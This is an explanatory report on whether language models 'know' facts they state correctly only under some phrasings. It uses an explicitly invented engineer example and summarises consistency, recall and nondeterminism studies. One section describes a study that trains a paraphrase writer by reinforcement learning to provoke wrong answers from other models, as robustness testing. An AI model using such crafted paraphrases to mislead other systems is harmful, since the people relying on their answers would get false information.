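# Whether a language model knows a fact it states correctly only under some phrasings

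## The case and the terms needed to discuss it

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and many people now ask them factual questions. A model may name the right city when a user phrases a question one way, but name the wrong city or none when the user asks the same thing in other words. Whether such a model knows the fact depends partly on how the program works and partly on what knowledge and belief are, which philosophers were disputing long before language models existed.

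Take an invented case. Henrik Solvang, a nineteenth-century Danish bridge engineer, was born in the town of Ribe, and a handful of documents in a model's training text mention it. A tester asks the model for his birthplace in ten ways, with the random element in the model's replies switched off. (Neither the engineer nor the model exists.)

| Phrasing | Reply |
|---|---|
| In which town was Henrik Solvang born? | Ribe |
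| Which town was Henrik Solvang born in? | Ribe |
| Henrik Solvang was born in which town? | Ribe |
| Name the town where Henrik Solvang was born. | Ribe |
| What town was the birthplace of Henrik Solvang? | Ribe |
| Which town is Henrik Solvang's birthplace? | Ribe |
| Henrik Solvang's town of birth is what? | Kolding |
| In what town did Henrik Solvang's birth take place? | Kolding |
| Give the town of Henrik Solvang's birth. | I don't know |
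| Henrik Solvang: born in what town? | I don't know |

Each exact string of words in the left column is a phrasing, and the ten together make up a paraphrase set. Six replies are correct, two are wrong and two are abstentions, which are replies that give no answer. Solvang's birthplace is a wording-dependent fact for this model, meaning that the model states it correctly under some phrasings in the set but not others. The model's accuracy on this fact across the set is six in ten. Coherence is how well the replies agree with one another, so a model that answered "Kolding" all ten times would be perfectly coherent even though every reply was wrong.

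### From a prompt to an answer

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training adjusts a very large collection of numbers, called the model's weights, which stay fixed once training ends. The weights encode information that determines how probable each possible next token is, given the text so far. After "The dog barked at the", for instance, a model may give "cat" a higher probability than "moon". Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, stress that the weights do not work like a database with a stored reply for each question.

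The text that a user supplies is the prompt. From its tokens the network computes a list of numbers, **h**, and from **h** a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In the notation of Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, the scores are z = W**h** + b, where W and b are part of the fixed weights, and the probability of token i is

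p(i | prompt) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

The wording of the question affects this calculation only through **h**. Rephrasing the question changes the tokens, which changes **h** and the scores, but the weights stay the same. Two phrasings with the same meaning can therefore give different tokens the highest score. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* that nothing in the usual training process is explicitly designed to prevent this.

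The closer the scores of the leading candidates, the smaller the shift needed to change the answer. Petroni and colleagues report some of these scores for BERT-large, a 2018 model that fills in a missing word. For the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, which is Florence, the model gave Rome and Florence the same log probability, −1.8, or about 17 percent each if the logarithms are natural ones. Naples followed at −1.9, so a slight change in the scores would reorder the list. For the city where Adolphe Adam died, the model gave Paris −0.5 (about 61 percent) and London −3.5 (about 3 percent), so only a large change would alter the top answer.

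The effect also occurs in newer models and in tasks other than recalling obscure birthplaces. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) reports that Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, gave three different totals when one counting instruction was phrased five ways: 14 under one phrasing, 8 under two, and the correct 10 under the other two. Counting differs from recall, but the model's weights were the same in all five runs.

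### Variation by wording and variation by chance

In everyday use, the program usually samples each token at random in proportion to its probability, so the same prompt can give different answers. Deterministic decoding uses no random sampling. Its most common form, greedy decoding, takes the most probable token at every step.

Sampling alone could produce the tally in the Solvang case. Suppose the tester had used a single phrasing ten times, with sampling on, and that this phrasing made "Ribe" 60 percent probable, "Kolding" 20 percent and "I don't know" 20 percent. The expected tally would be six, two and two, the same as in the table, even though the wording never changed. For this reason, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used deterministic decoding in *Same Question, Different Answers* when they compared models' answers across paraphrases. Deterministic decoding removes the chance variation,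 so a difference between the answers to two phrasings can be attributed to the phrasings.

In practice, some chance variation always remains. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers, which shifts the scores slightly. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) gives this explanation, following work at Thinking Machines Lab. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) demonstrates the effect on a small scale with one fixed prompt, Qwen3-8B and greedy decoding. When the prompt ran in a batch of eight identical copies, the output differed from that of a single run starting at the 58th token, while batches of 32 and 128 gave the same output as the single run. The effect can be larger for models that write out long chains of reasoning. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*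 (2025) tested twelve combinations of hardware and batch size. In low-precision arithmetic, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics contest varied with a standard deviation of up to 9 percent, and higher precision removed nearly all of this variation.

Such disturbances have far fewer steps in which to change a one-word answer, though they could still change it when two candidates are nearly tied, like Rome and Florence. The sensible precaution is to put each phrasing to the model several times on the same machine. In the invented case, we assume that each phrasing gets the same reply every time the tester repeats it.

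### What makes two questions paraphrases

The puzzle also depends on all ten questions asking the same thing. If one had asked where Solvang grew up, "Kolding" might have been the right answer to it, and a model that answered "Kolding" there and "Ribe" elsewhere would not have contradicted itself. "Where was Solvang from?" is already a doubtful case, since people use it to ask either where someone was born or where they grew up.

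Paraphrases here are phrasings that ask for the same information and have the same correct answer, so that anyone who understands both can see, without further facts, that an answer to one answers the other. Sharing a correct answer is not enough. "Which is the oldest town in Denmark?" also has the answer "Ribe", but it is not a paraphrase of a question about an engineer. Nor is "Where was the designer of the old Varde bridge born?" a paraphrase, even if Solvang designed the bridge, because someone could know where Solvang was born without knowing that he designed it. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) connects paraphrase with the philosopher Gottlob Frege's point that two descriptions can pick out one object by different routes, as "the intersection of a and b" and "the intersection of b and c" may pick out one point. That criterion is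 too broad for this report, because it can take a discovery to learn that two descriptions pick out the same object.

Researchers apply looser tests. Elazar and colleagues used "quasi-paraphrases", a deliberately fuzzy notion. Language-processing students checked a sample of the pairs and agreed that 95.5 percent were paraphrases. The team also limited their measure to relations with a single right answer, because two different answers can otherwise both be correct, as when Greece and Kosovo are each named as a neighbor of Albania. They did not count naming a city in one answer and its country in the other as a contradiction. Faghih and colleagues were stricter. They used one model to judge whether each rewording asked for exactly the same information, and another to test whether each question followed from the other. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 of the surviving pairs and judged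 92 to 98 percent of them equivalent, depending on the dataset. A few percent of the pairs may therefore still differ in meaning, which matters much less for large measured effects than for small ones.

### Saying, believing and knowing

Producing the sentence "Solvang was born in Ribe", believing it, and knowing it are three different things. People don't distinguish them in conversation because they usually occur together.

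Asserting something involves more than uttering it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, illustrate this with a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, since people can fail to notice rain, but nobody can sensibly assert it. A speaker who asserts something presents herself as believing it or having grounds for it, and in the second half of the sentence she takes that back. The absurdity disappears when a pupil reads the sentence aloud from a worksheet, because reading it doesn't commit her to what it says. Philosophers still debate whether a language model can assert anything. The verb "state" avoids the issue, because a model states a fact if it produces a sentence that expresses it, with or without commitment.

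A belief is a state of the believer that outlasts any particular remark. A historian who believes that Solvang came from Ribe still believes it while she talks about something else or sleeps. The ten replies in the table are therefore at most evidence about whether the model has a belief, not beliefs themselves. "Kolding" is a different kind of evidence from "I don't know", because only "Kolding" names a town that conflicts with "Ribe".

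Knowledge requires more than belief. In an example from *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024), Mary believes that the capital of Germany is Hamburg, but she cannot know it because it is false. A true belief is not always knowledge either, since it can be a lucky guess. Even a true belief held for a reason can fall short. John looks into a field, mistakes a dog for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, hidden from his view, so his belief is true and he has some justification for it, but most people would deny that he knows. Philosophers usually hold that knowledge is at least true belief that is not right by luck. Some reject this view, and those who accept it disagree about what excludes luck. Fierro and colleagues set out several rival definitions in a form that applies to language models.

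The clause about luck is hard to apply to the Solvang case. A user who types the first phrasing gets a true answer, one who types the seventh gets a false answer, and neither has any reason to suspect that the wording matters. It is unclear whether the first user's answer is right by luck, or whether the model has the fact and a fault caused the false answer.

### How the question arose

Petroni and colleagues gave the question its modern form in 2019, when they counted a model as knowing a fact if it correctly completed a fill-in-the-blank sentence expressing it, such as "Dante was born in ___". They wrote one sentence pattern by hand for each type of fact, and BERT-large put the right word first for 32.3 percent of the facts in their largest collection. They recognized that other patterns would do better or worse, and so argued that their figures were a lower bound on what the models knew.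 As Fierro and colleagues note, this approach requires only one successful wording, so the Solvang model would count as knowing its fact. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases* (2020), Heinzerling and Inui trained models to memorize statements and then queried them in different words. Without extra training on the new wording, the models recalled the statements only when the wording was very similar to what they had memorized.

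In 2021, Elazar and colleagues measured the problem directly with 328 sentence patterns covering 38 types of fact. For the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw, who was born in Amsterdam, BERT-large completed "was born in" with Amsterdam, "is native to" with Madagascar, and a pattern ending in "-born person" with Luxembourg. Madagascar is wrong even if a native of a place need not have been born there. On average across types of fact, the model was right under the standard pattern 48.1 percent of the time and right under every pattern 29.5 percent of the time. For 65.7 percent of facts, it was right under at least one pattern. A researcher who required only one correct answer would therefore credit the model with much more knowledge than one who required a correct answer under every pattern. The test was also easy, because the model could choose only from a list of plausible answers.

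Elazar and colleagues measured coherence as the share of pattern pairs for a fact that gave matching answers, which was 61.1 percent for BERT-large. The ten phrasings in the Solvang case make 45 pairs. Fifteen pairs agree on Ribe, one on Kolding and one on having no answer, so 17 of 45 match, or 38 percent. BERT could not abstain, so a closer comparison leaves out the abstentions, and 16 of the remaining 28 pairs match, or 57 percent.

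Later researchers have often required more than one success. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) treat a fact as reliably available only if the model answers both a question and an independent paraphrase correctly. Two phrasings drawn at random from the table would pass that test one time in three. Faghih and colleagues, who found wording-dependent answers in thirteen newer models, report both success under at least one phrasing, as a sign of latent knowledge, and success under all phrasings, as a sign of reliable knowledge. These measures describe the pattern precisely, but they don't establish which of them, if any, measures knowledge.

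### Three possible verdicts

Someone might argue that the Solvang model knows where he was born, because the information is somewhere in its weights, its six correct answers are hard to explain otherwise, and its four failures resemble those of a person with a name on the tip of her tongue.

Someone else might hold that the model does not know the fact, because a person who knew the town and understood all ten questions would give the same answer to each. On this view, a source that answers Kolding whenever the wording changes does not know the fact, even if it often gives the right answer.

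The question may also have no yes-or-no answer. "Knows" and "believes" developed to describe people, who mostly give consistent answers to a simple question, and the words may not apply clearly where the answers conflict. On this view, once the ten replies and what produced them have been fully described, there is no further fact about whether the model knows. Belief and knowledge may also need different answers, since a model might believe that Solvang came from Ribe without knowing it.

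## How often correct answers depend on wording

Real models also get many facts right only under some phrasings, as the invented model does with Solvang's birthplace. The figures Elazar and colleagues gave for BERT-large imply that it got roughly 36 percent of facts right under some patterns but not all.

One possible explanation is that the model never properly learned those facts. Heinzerling and Inui could set this explanation aside in their 2020 experiments because they taught the model the facts themselves. They trained RoBERTa-base, a close relative of BERT, on 100,000 sentences of the form "S was born in O" and 100,000 of the form "S died in O". Using both forms meant the model could not succeed merely by linking each name to one place. After training, it completed 98 percent of the sentences correctly. Adding an ellipsis to the birth sentence reduced recall to 95 percent, and turning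 the sentence into a question reduced it to 32 percent. Recall was only 20 percent with "S is from O", though that wording is as ambiguous as asking where Solvang was from. Recall tended to be lower when the model's internal representation of a wording was further from that of the memorized sentence (the correlation was −0.68).

A model trained on only one wording of each fact is an extreme case, because ordinary training text often states a fact in several ways. Tests on widely used models give a better idea of how often correct answers depend on wording.

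### Scoring a whole paraphrase set

Faghih and colleagues tested thirteen models on sets of paraphrased questions: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini from OpenAI, two Llama models from Meta, and seven Qwen models from Alibaba. The original questions came from four public test sets. SimpleQA (1,129 questions in their sample) contains questions with short factual answers, and TruthfulQA (511) contains questions that people often answer with a popular falsehood. GSM8K (989) and MATH-500 (152) contain mathematics problems.

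GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, following a hint to, for example, reorder the clauses, use synonyms or sound more formal. The team dropped any paraphrase that shared 80 percent or more of its words with the original, because a near copy would test very little, and then checked the meaning of the rest. About eight paraphrases per question remained on GSM8K. Four models graded the answers to the factual questions as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and a grade counted only if at least three agreed, including both OpenAI graders.

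To define the main measures, let c_ij be 1 if the model answers question i correctly under phrasing j, and 0 if it gives a wrong answer or abstains. For N questions,

A_any = (1/N) Σ_i max_j c_ij

A_dist = (1/N) Σ_i mean_j c_ij

A_strict = (1/N) Σ_i min_j c_ij.

A_any is the share of questions that the model answers correctly under at least one phrasing, A_dist is its average accuracy over the phrasings, and A_strict is the share that it answers correctly under all of them. A_any − A_strict is therefore the share of questions that it answers correctly under some phrasings but not all.

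The team also measured the mismatch rate, which is the share of questions whose grade under the original wording differs from the most common grade across the paraphrases. In addition, they counted the sets with at least two different grades. They call these sets non-deterministic, even though they had switched off random sampling.

Solvang's birthplace would count toward A_any but not A_strict, and would contribute 0.6 to the average. The answers to its set of phrasings include all three grades. Whether it counted as a mismatch would depend on which phrasing the test set used as the original. "In which town was Henrik Solvang born?" gets the most common grade, "correct", but "Henrik Solvang's town of birth is what?" gets a different one.

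### Steady averages and changing answers

Average accuracy gives little sign that correct answers depend on wording. Across the thirteen models and four test sets, average accuracy over the phrasings mostly stayed within 5 percentage points of accuracy on the original wording, and the largest difference was 7.3 points. GPT-4.1 answered 38.3 percent of the SimpleQA questions correctly in their original wording and 37.4 percent on average across the phrasings. When Faghih and colleagues scored each question by the most common grade across its phrasings, accuracy was 38.4 percent.

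Accuracy barely moved, even though the mismatch rate was 13.94 percent, because gains and losses canceled out. Of the questions that GPT-4.1 answered correctly in the original wording, 11.3 percent lost their correct grade when the majority decided, which lowered accuracy by about 4.3 points. Of the remaining questions, 7.2 percent became correct, which raised it by about 4.4 points. These changes make up 8.8 of the 13.9 points of mismatch. The other 5 points or so are changes between wrong answers and abstentions.

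GPT-4.1 answered 49.2 percent of the questions correctly under at least one phrasing and 25.0 percent under all of them. It therefore answered 24.2 percent correctly under some phrasings but not others. These wording-dependent facts make up about half of the facts it ever stated correctly.

Some of the paper's other figures conflict. In its main results, 29.71 percent of GPT-4.1's SimpleQA sets have more than one grade, but a more detailed breakdown implies about 39 percent, which is probably the figure that covers every phrasing. On TruthfulQA, the main results give 21 percent for the same model, yet it got 27 percent of questions right under only some phrasings. The first figure could not be lower than the second if both covered the same phrasings. For GSM8K, the paper gives GPT-4.1 an all-correct accuracy of 70.0 percent in one place and 87.2 percent in another. The lower figure fits better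 with the reported 8 percent chance that two phrasings of the same question get different grades, which requires at least 15 percent of the sets to be mixed. The higher figure would leave only 9 percent mixed.

Faulty paraphrases could also inflate the results. Human agreement that the pairs were equivalent was lowest on GSM8K, at 92.4 percent. When the team also required GPT-5 to approve each GSM8K paraphrase, agreement rose to about 97.7 percent and GPT-4.1's mismatch rate fell from 3.09 to 1.98 percent. GPT-4.1-mini's rate fell from 2.66 to 1.35 percent, but GPT-3.5's stayed at about 12.7 percent. Changes of meaning may therefore explain a third to a half of the strongest models' few mismatches on GSM8K, but little of the much higher mismatch rate of weaker models. They probably explain at most a small part of GPT-4.1's 24 percent mismatch rate on SimpleQA, where human agreement was 96.9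 percent.

### Changes that involve no correct answer

Counting sets with more than one grade is a poor way to find wording-dependent facts, because it includes sets where the model only switches between a wrong answer and an abstention. The SimpleQA results for seven of the models show how much this count can differ from the number of wording-dependent facts. All figures are percentages of questions.

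| Model | Correct in original wording | Correct under at least one phrasing | Correct under all phrasings | Correct under some only | Sets with more than one grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3 | 49.2 | 25.0 | 24.2 | 29.7 |
| GPT-4o | 19.8 | 31.0 | 7.6 | 23.4 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15.7 | 22.5 | 8.4 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.1 | 14.8 | 2.1 | 12.7 | 39.8 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 4.2 | 8.7 | 1.6 | 7.1 | 35.5 |
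| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.9 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 1.1 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 47.2 |

Qwen-3 1.7B has the most sets with mixed grades but the fewest wording-dependent facts. In the original wording it answered wrongly 36.5 percent of the time and abstained 62.4 percent of the time, and rephrasing mostly switched it between the two. At least 45 of its 47 points of instability involve no correct answer, so there is nothing in those cases that it could be credited with knowing. Llama-3.1 8B states about as few of the facts correctly, but it looks very stable because it abstained on 95.9 percent of the original questions.

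The three grades can also hide changes in a model's answers. A model that named Kolding under one phrasing and Odense under another would be graded incorrect both times. The mathematics results give an idea of how much this can matter, because there the team also compared the models' numerical answers. When they graded Llama-3 8B's answers to MATH-500 only as right or wrong, the most common grade covered an average of 91.7 percent of a question's phrasings, while the most common number covered 60.0 percent.

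### Model size and step-by-step reasoning

Larger models answered more consistently on most of these tests. Across the six Qwen-3 models, which range from 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights, the mismatch rate fell from 17.7 percent for the smallest to 4.1 percent for the largest on GSM8K, and from 21.9 to 13.7 percent on TruthfulQA. On SimpleQA the smallest model had the lowest rate, 9.1 percent, probably because it abstained on 90 percent of the questions and so gave few answers that could differ between phrasings. The rate was 21.8 percent for the next size up and 15.0 percent for the largest.

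GPT-4.1 answers 24 percent of SimpleQA questions correctly under some wordings but not others, compared with 2 percent for Qwen-3 1.7B. These questions make up about half of those GPT-4.1 ever got right, but nearly nine in ten of those Qwen-3 1.7B ever got right. A very weak model has few correct answers to lose when the wording changes, and a perfect one would lose none, so the number of wording-dependent facts is highest somewhere in between.

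The Qwen-3 models can also write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This improved both accuracy and consistency on average across the four test sets. For the 32-billion-weight model, reasoning reduced the mismatch rate on MATH-500 from 6.2 to 2.1 percent. On TruthfulQA it raised all-correct accuracy from 44.1 to 69.8 percent, but the comparison is inexact because the first figure covers 388 questions and the second only 275.

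SimpleQA is the exception, because reasoning raised the mismatch rate there for four of the six model sizes, including the largest, where it went from 15.0 to 20.5 percent. This is unsurprising, since a model can't work out where an obscure engineer was born the way it can work out a sum. In the smallest model, reasoning cut abstentions from 90.3 to 38.2 percent and raised wrong answers from 9.7 to 61.2 percent. Its mismatch rate tripled, but almost none of that increase came from facts it could sometimes state.

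### Lucky successes and unlucky failures

A correct answer under one phrasing may be a lucky guess. Faghih and colleagues reply that a random guess would almost never be right, because a question such as "What is the capital of France?" has thousands of possible answers, even counting only the names of cities. But a model's guesses aren't spread evenly over thousands of cities. A model that had learned only that Solvang was Danish could still favor Danish towns, especially well-known ones. BERT-large rated Florence and Rome equally likely as Conti's birthplace, and had roughly a one-in-six chance of being right without preferring the true answer to its nearest rival.

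The more phrasings a model is tested on, the more likely it is to answer at least one correctly by luck. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of answering correctly under each of ten phrasings, and the outcomes are independent. It fails under all ten with probability 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, so it gets at least one right about 65 percent of the time. A test that requires a correct answer under every phrasing has the opposite problem, because it can fail a model that usually answers correctly. A model with a 90 percent chance under each phrasing gets all ten right with probability 0.9^10, so it fails this test about 65 percent of the time. Both errors become more likely as phrasings are added, reaching about 88 percent with twenty.

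Real phrasings are not independent. They share a name and a meaning, and the same weights process them all, so success under one makes success under another more likely. Each of the 65 percent figures would fall to 19 percent if the ten phrasings behaved like two independent ones, and to 10 percent if all ten always got the same reply. Even so, a model can still pass the all-correct test by luck. If it guessed Copenhagen for every Danish engineer, it would be right under every phrasing about the engineers who came from there.

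A small amount of luck is enough to produce some of the published figures. Among the SimpleQA questions that GPT-4.1 missed in the original wording, it answered 20.4 percent correctly under at least one paraphrase. If each question had eight independent paraphrases, a 2.8 percent chance of a correct answer on each would produce that result. The true number of paraphrases varies and they are not independent, but the calculation shows why A_any is weak evidence that a model has a fact stored in its weights.

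The number of correct answers is more informative than whether there was at least one. If the Solvang model had an independent 10 percent chance under each phrasing, it would get six or more of ten right only about once in 7,000 attempts. For GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, the most common grade covered 89.8 percent of the phrasings of an average question. Since many sets were unanimous, somewhere between a quarter and a third of the replies in the mixed sets must have differed from the majority grade. A typical mixed set therefore has more than one differing reply in ten.

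Faghih and colleagues also tried to recover the missing answers by having each model write several paraphrases of a SimpleQA question before answering it. Correct answers increased for six of the seven models, and fell from 20.9 to 18.4 percent for GPT-4o. The team took the increases as evidence that the models already had the knowledge. GPT-3.5's increase looks more like extra guessing than better recall. Its correct answers rose from 9.2 to 12.3 percent, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5 to 68.2 percent as it abstained less. Only about one in ten of the additional answers was correct, compared with nearly one in five of its earlier answers. GPT-4.1's results support the team's interpretation better, since its correct answers rose from 39.4 to 41.8 percent while its wrong answers hardly changed.

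### Paraphrases designed to cause errors

A tester can deliberately search for a phrasing that makes a model fail. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write paraphrases that cause other models to answer incorrectly. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several outputs and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. In the first stage, a paraphrase scored points for keeping the meaning of the question and for differing from the other paraphrases in its group. In the second, it scored only if it also caused a question-answering model, Qwen2.5-3B, to give an answer that did not fully match the correct one, with more points for a clear error. In both stages, a paraphrase scored nothing if the model DeepSeek-V3 classified it as changing the question's meaning.

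The team then tested eight models on SimpleQuestions, another set of short factual questions. They used deterministic decoding and kept only the questions that each model had first answered correctly. They counted how often a single paraphrase produced a wrong answer, and how often at least one of five did. The last column of the table shows the five-paraphrase rate calculated as if errors under different paraphrases were independent and equally likely for every question.

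| Model | Wrong under one paraphrase (%) | Wrong under at least one of five (%) | Expected if independent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1 | 86.7 | 92.3 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 34.8 | 71.1 | 88.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.8 | 51.4 | 92.1 |
| GPT-5 | 9.9 | 26.0 | 40.7 |

Qwen2.5-3B and DeepSeek-V3 failed equally often under a single paraphrase. Across the five paraphrases, however, Qwen2.5-3B failed at least once on almost every fact it had stated correctly, while DeepSeek-V3 failed on only about half of its facts. The paraphrase writer had trained against Qwen2.5-3B, which may have exposed more of that model's weak points.

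GPT-5 is newer than any GPT model that Faghih and colleagues tested for consistency, and it answered much more consistently than the other models here. Even so, it failed to repeat about a quarter of its correct SimpleQuestions answers under at least one of five paraphrases. The figure was 17.6 percent on PopQA, another factual test set, and 14.6 percent on TruthfulQA. It was higher for GPT-4.1 with ordinary paraphrases on SimpleQA, at about 35 percent, but the questions and the number of paraphrases differ too much for a direct comparison. GPT-5 is no longer a current model, and its successors may do better.

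These rates do not show how often ordinary users would meet an error. The instructions to the paraphrase writer suggested double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language, which few people use when asking factual questions. The difficult style may cause more of the errors than the writer's special training does. With the same instructions but no special training, DeepSeek-V3 wrote TruthfulQA paraphrases that misled Qwen2.5-7B 50.8 percent of the time, compared with 45.5 percent for the trained writer.

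Some of the errors may also come from paraphrases that changed the meaning of the question. Human annotators checked paraphrases of 100 TruthfulQA questions and judged 83 percent of single paraphrases equivalent to the original, while DeepSeek-V3 accepted 87.5 percent across the full set. The difference could be due to chance because the human sample was so small. If it is real, a few percent of the accepted paraphrases had changed the question, which could explain much of GPT-5's 6.2 percent single-paraphrase error rate on TruthfulQA, but not the smaller models' rates above 40 percent on the same questions.

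### Training models to answer consistently

Yu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B further on their paraphrases, each paired with the correct answer. On SimpleQuestions, the share of questions the model answered correctly under every phrasing rose from 6.1 to 16.9 percent, while the share it answered correctly under at least one fell from 38.3 to 35.4 percent. The share it answered correctly under only some phrasings therefore fell from 32 to about 19 percent. On PopQA, which had supplied no training questions, that share fell from 21 to 15 percent. The team concluded that the model had mainly become more consistent on facts it could already state. The small drop in questions answered correctly under at least one phrasing would be expected if some of the earlier correct answers had been lucky, though the training may also have made the model lose a few facts.

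In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) tested Llama-3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions, where a model's choice can depend on the order of the options as well as the wording. Choi gave the model each question in three wordings, with eight orders of the options per wording, and counted a wording as passed only if the model chose correctly in all eight. The model passed under one or two of the three wordings for 24 percent of the general-knowledge questions and 39 percent of the mathematics questions. Some of these cases may be due more to the order of the options than to the wording, since one wrong answer in eight fails a wording.

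Choi kept only these inconsistent cases as a test for other models, so their scores on it do not show how common the pattern is in general. The measure of consistency, XParaCon, is based on how much a model's accuracy varies across the three wordings of a question:

XParaCon = −log₂(average standard deviation of accuracy across the wordings).

Higher scores mean more consistent answers. On general knowledge, Llama-3.1 8B scored 2.19 (an average standard deviation of 0.22) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3.43 (0.09). Choi had chosen questions that Llama-3.1 8B answered inconsistently, so that model was bound to score badly.

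More consistent models were not always more accurate. On the mathematics questions, Mistral 7B scored 2.73 for consistency but got 34 percent right, while Llama-3.1 8B scored 1.92 and got 74 percent right. Choi then trained the smaller models to restate each question and check that the same option was still correct before choosing it. On general knowledge, all three became both more consistent and more accurate. On mathematics, Llama-3.1 8B's consistency score rose to 2.32, but its accuracy fell to 69 percent.

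## Stored information that only some questions reach

The consistency gains Yu and colleagues achieved with Qwen3-8B suggest that its weights already stored many facts that the model produced only in response to some questions. A model encodes a fact if its weights store that fact, and the fact is accessible relative to a question if that question makes the model produce it. Rewording a question can change which facts are accessible but not which facts the model encodes.

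One correct answer can be good evidence that a model has encoded a fact but poor evidence of general access to it. The question "In which town was Henrik Solvang born?" does not contain the name Ribe, so if the model replies "Ribe", and the reply is not a lucky guess, the information must have come from the weights. Other questions may not bring it out, and general access requires that all of them do. The measure "correct under at least one phrasing" also relies on one correct answer being enough to show encoding, and it is just as exposed to guesses.

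### Testing storage and recall separately

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how many factual errors come from missing information and how many from failed recall. They collected more than 4 million responses from 13 models made by OpenAI and Google. Their test set, WikiProfile, has ten questions for each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which developers very probably include in training text.

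One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money. To test encoding, the team had each model continue the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name. In a second version, a question asking for the bassist replaced the unfinished sentence. To test recall, the team left out the article and asked four questions. Two asked for the bassist, one in words close to the article's and one more conversationally. The other two gave Paterson's name and asked for the band. Another four questions were multiple-choice versions of these.

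Each model answered every question eight times with random sampling on. The grade for a question q is

g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers).

Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if g(q) is above 0.5 for at least one of the two encoding questions, and as known if g(q) is above 0.5 for all four recall questions. They test recall with and without thinking, the intermediate text a model writes before its answer. They test encoding only without thinking, because a model that thinks might work out a fact that isn't stored in its weights. They use the results to sort facts into five profiles.

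| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |

The team uses "known" as a label for test results, and a philosopher could dispute that use. A recall failure also need not mean that the model's success depends on wording. "Which band did Paterson help to form?" and "Which bassist helped to form Love and Money?" are not paraphrases, because they have different answers. For 40 to 50 percent of the facts that the team did not count as known, the larger models failed only on the reversed questions.

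### Where recall fails

GPT-5 and the Gemini-3 models encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts. Without thinking, they failed the recall test on between a quarter and a third of all facts, and even with thinking they failed on 11 to 12 percent. Smaller models more often lacked the information. In Google's Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85 percent of facts in the smallest model to 23 percent in the largest, but recall failures became more common because the larger models had stored more facts that they could fail to recall. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall rather than storage now limits the factual accuracy of the strongest models.

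The definitions produce part of this gap. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two questions, but it counts as known only if the model passes each of four. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of passing any question, with or without the article, and the outcomes are independent. It would then encode 1 − 0.1², or 99 percent, of the facts and know 0.9⁴, or 66 percent. Those figures are close to the published ones, even though recall here is no harder than completing the article. Real outcomes for the same fact are not independent, which makes the built-in gap smaller, but the headline comparison still overstates how much harder recall is.

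The same problem affects the results for rare facts. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5 percent of facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and 94.5 percent from the least visited fifth. Of the encoded facts, it recalled 84.6 percent of the popular ones and 63.3 percent of the rare ones. If success on each question is independent, those recall rates imply that the model passes about 96 percent of single questions on popular facts and 89 percent on rare ones, which would give encoding rates of 99.8 and 98.8 percent. A wide gap in recall can therefore occur with a narrow gap in encoding even if rare facts are not especially hard to reach.

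Reversed questions give better evidence, because the team applied the same rule in both directions. Without thinking, GPT-5 passed both ordinary questions for 82.9 percent of its encoded facts and both reversed questions for 74 percent. When the models chose from four options, reversed questions were easier than ordinary ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. The models evidently stored some link from Paterson to the band, which let them choose the band's name but not always produce it.

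Calderon and colleagues also report that phrasing made no difference. None of their 104 statistical tests comparing the closer wording with the conversational one was significant after correction for the number of tests. These tests compared overall success rates, so they don't contradict the evidence that some facts depend on wording. If a model stated 200 facts correctly only under the closer wording and another 200 only under the conversational one, the two rates would be identical even though 400 facts depended on wording. Gains and losses similarly canceled out across paraphrases of SimpleQA questions, leaving GPT-4.1's average accuracy almost unchanged.

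### How thinking helps

With thinking, the models designed to use it recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had encoded but not recalled directly, and no more than 20 percent of the facts they had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues infer that thinking mostly helps a model retrieve what it has stored. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because an encoded fact may have missed the "known" label by one question out of four, while a model will usually fail all four questions about a fact absent from its weights and so must correct more answers to earn the label.

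Thinking improved recall most where direct recall was weakest. It added 20.1 points to Gemini-3-Pro's recall of rare facts and 11.3 to its recall of popular ones. It added 19 points to GPT-5's recall on reversed questions and 12 on ordinary ones, which reduced the gap between them from 9 points to 2.

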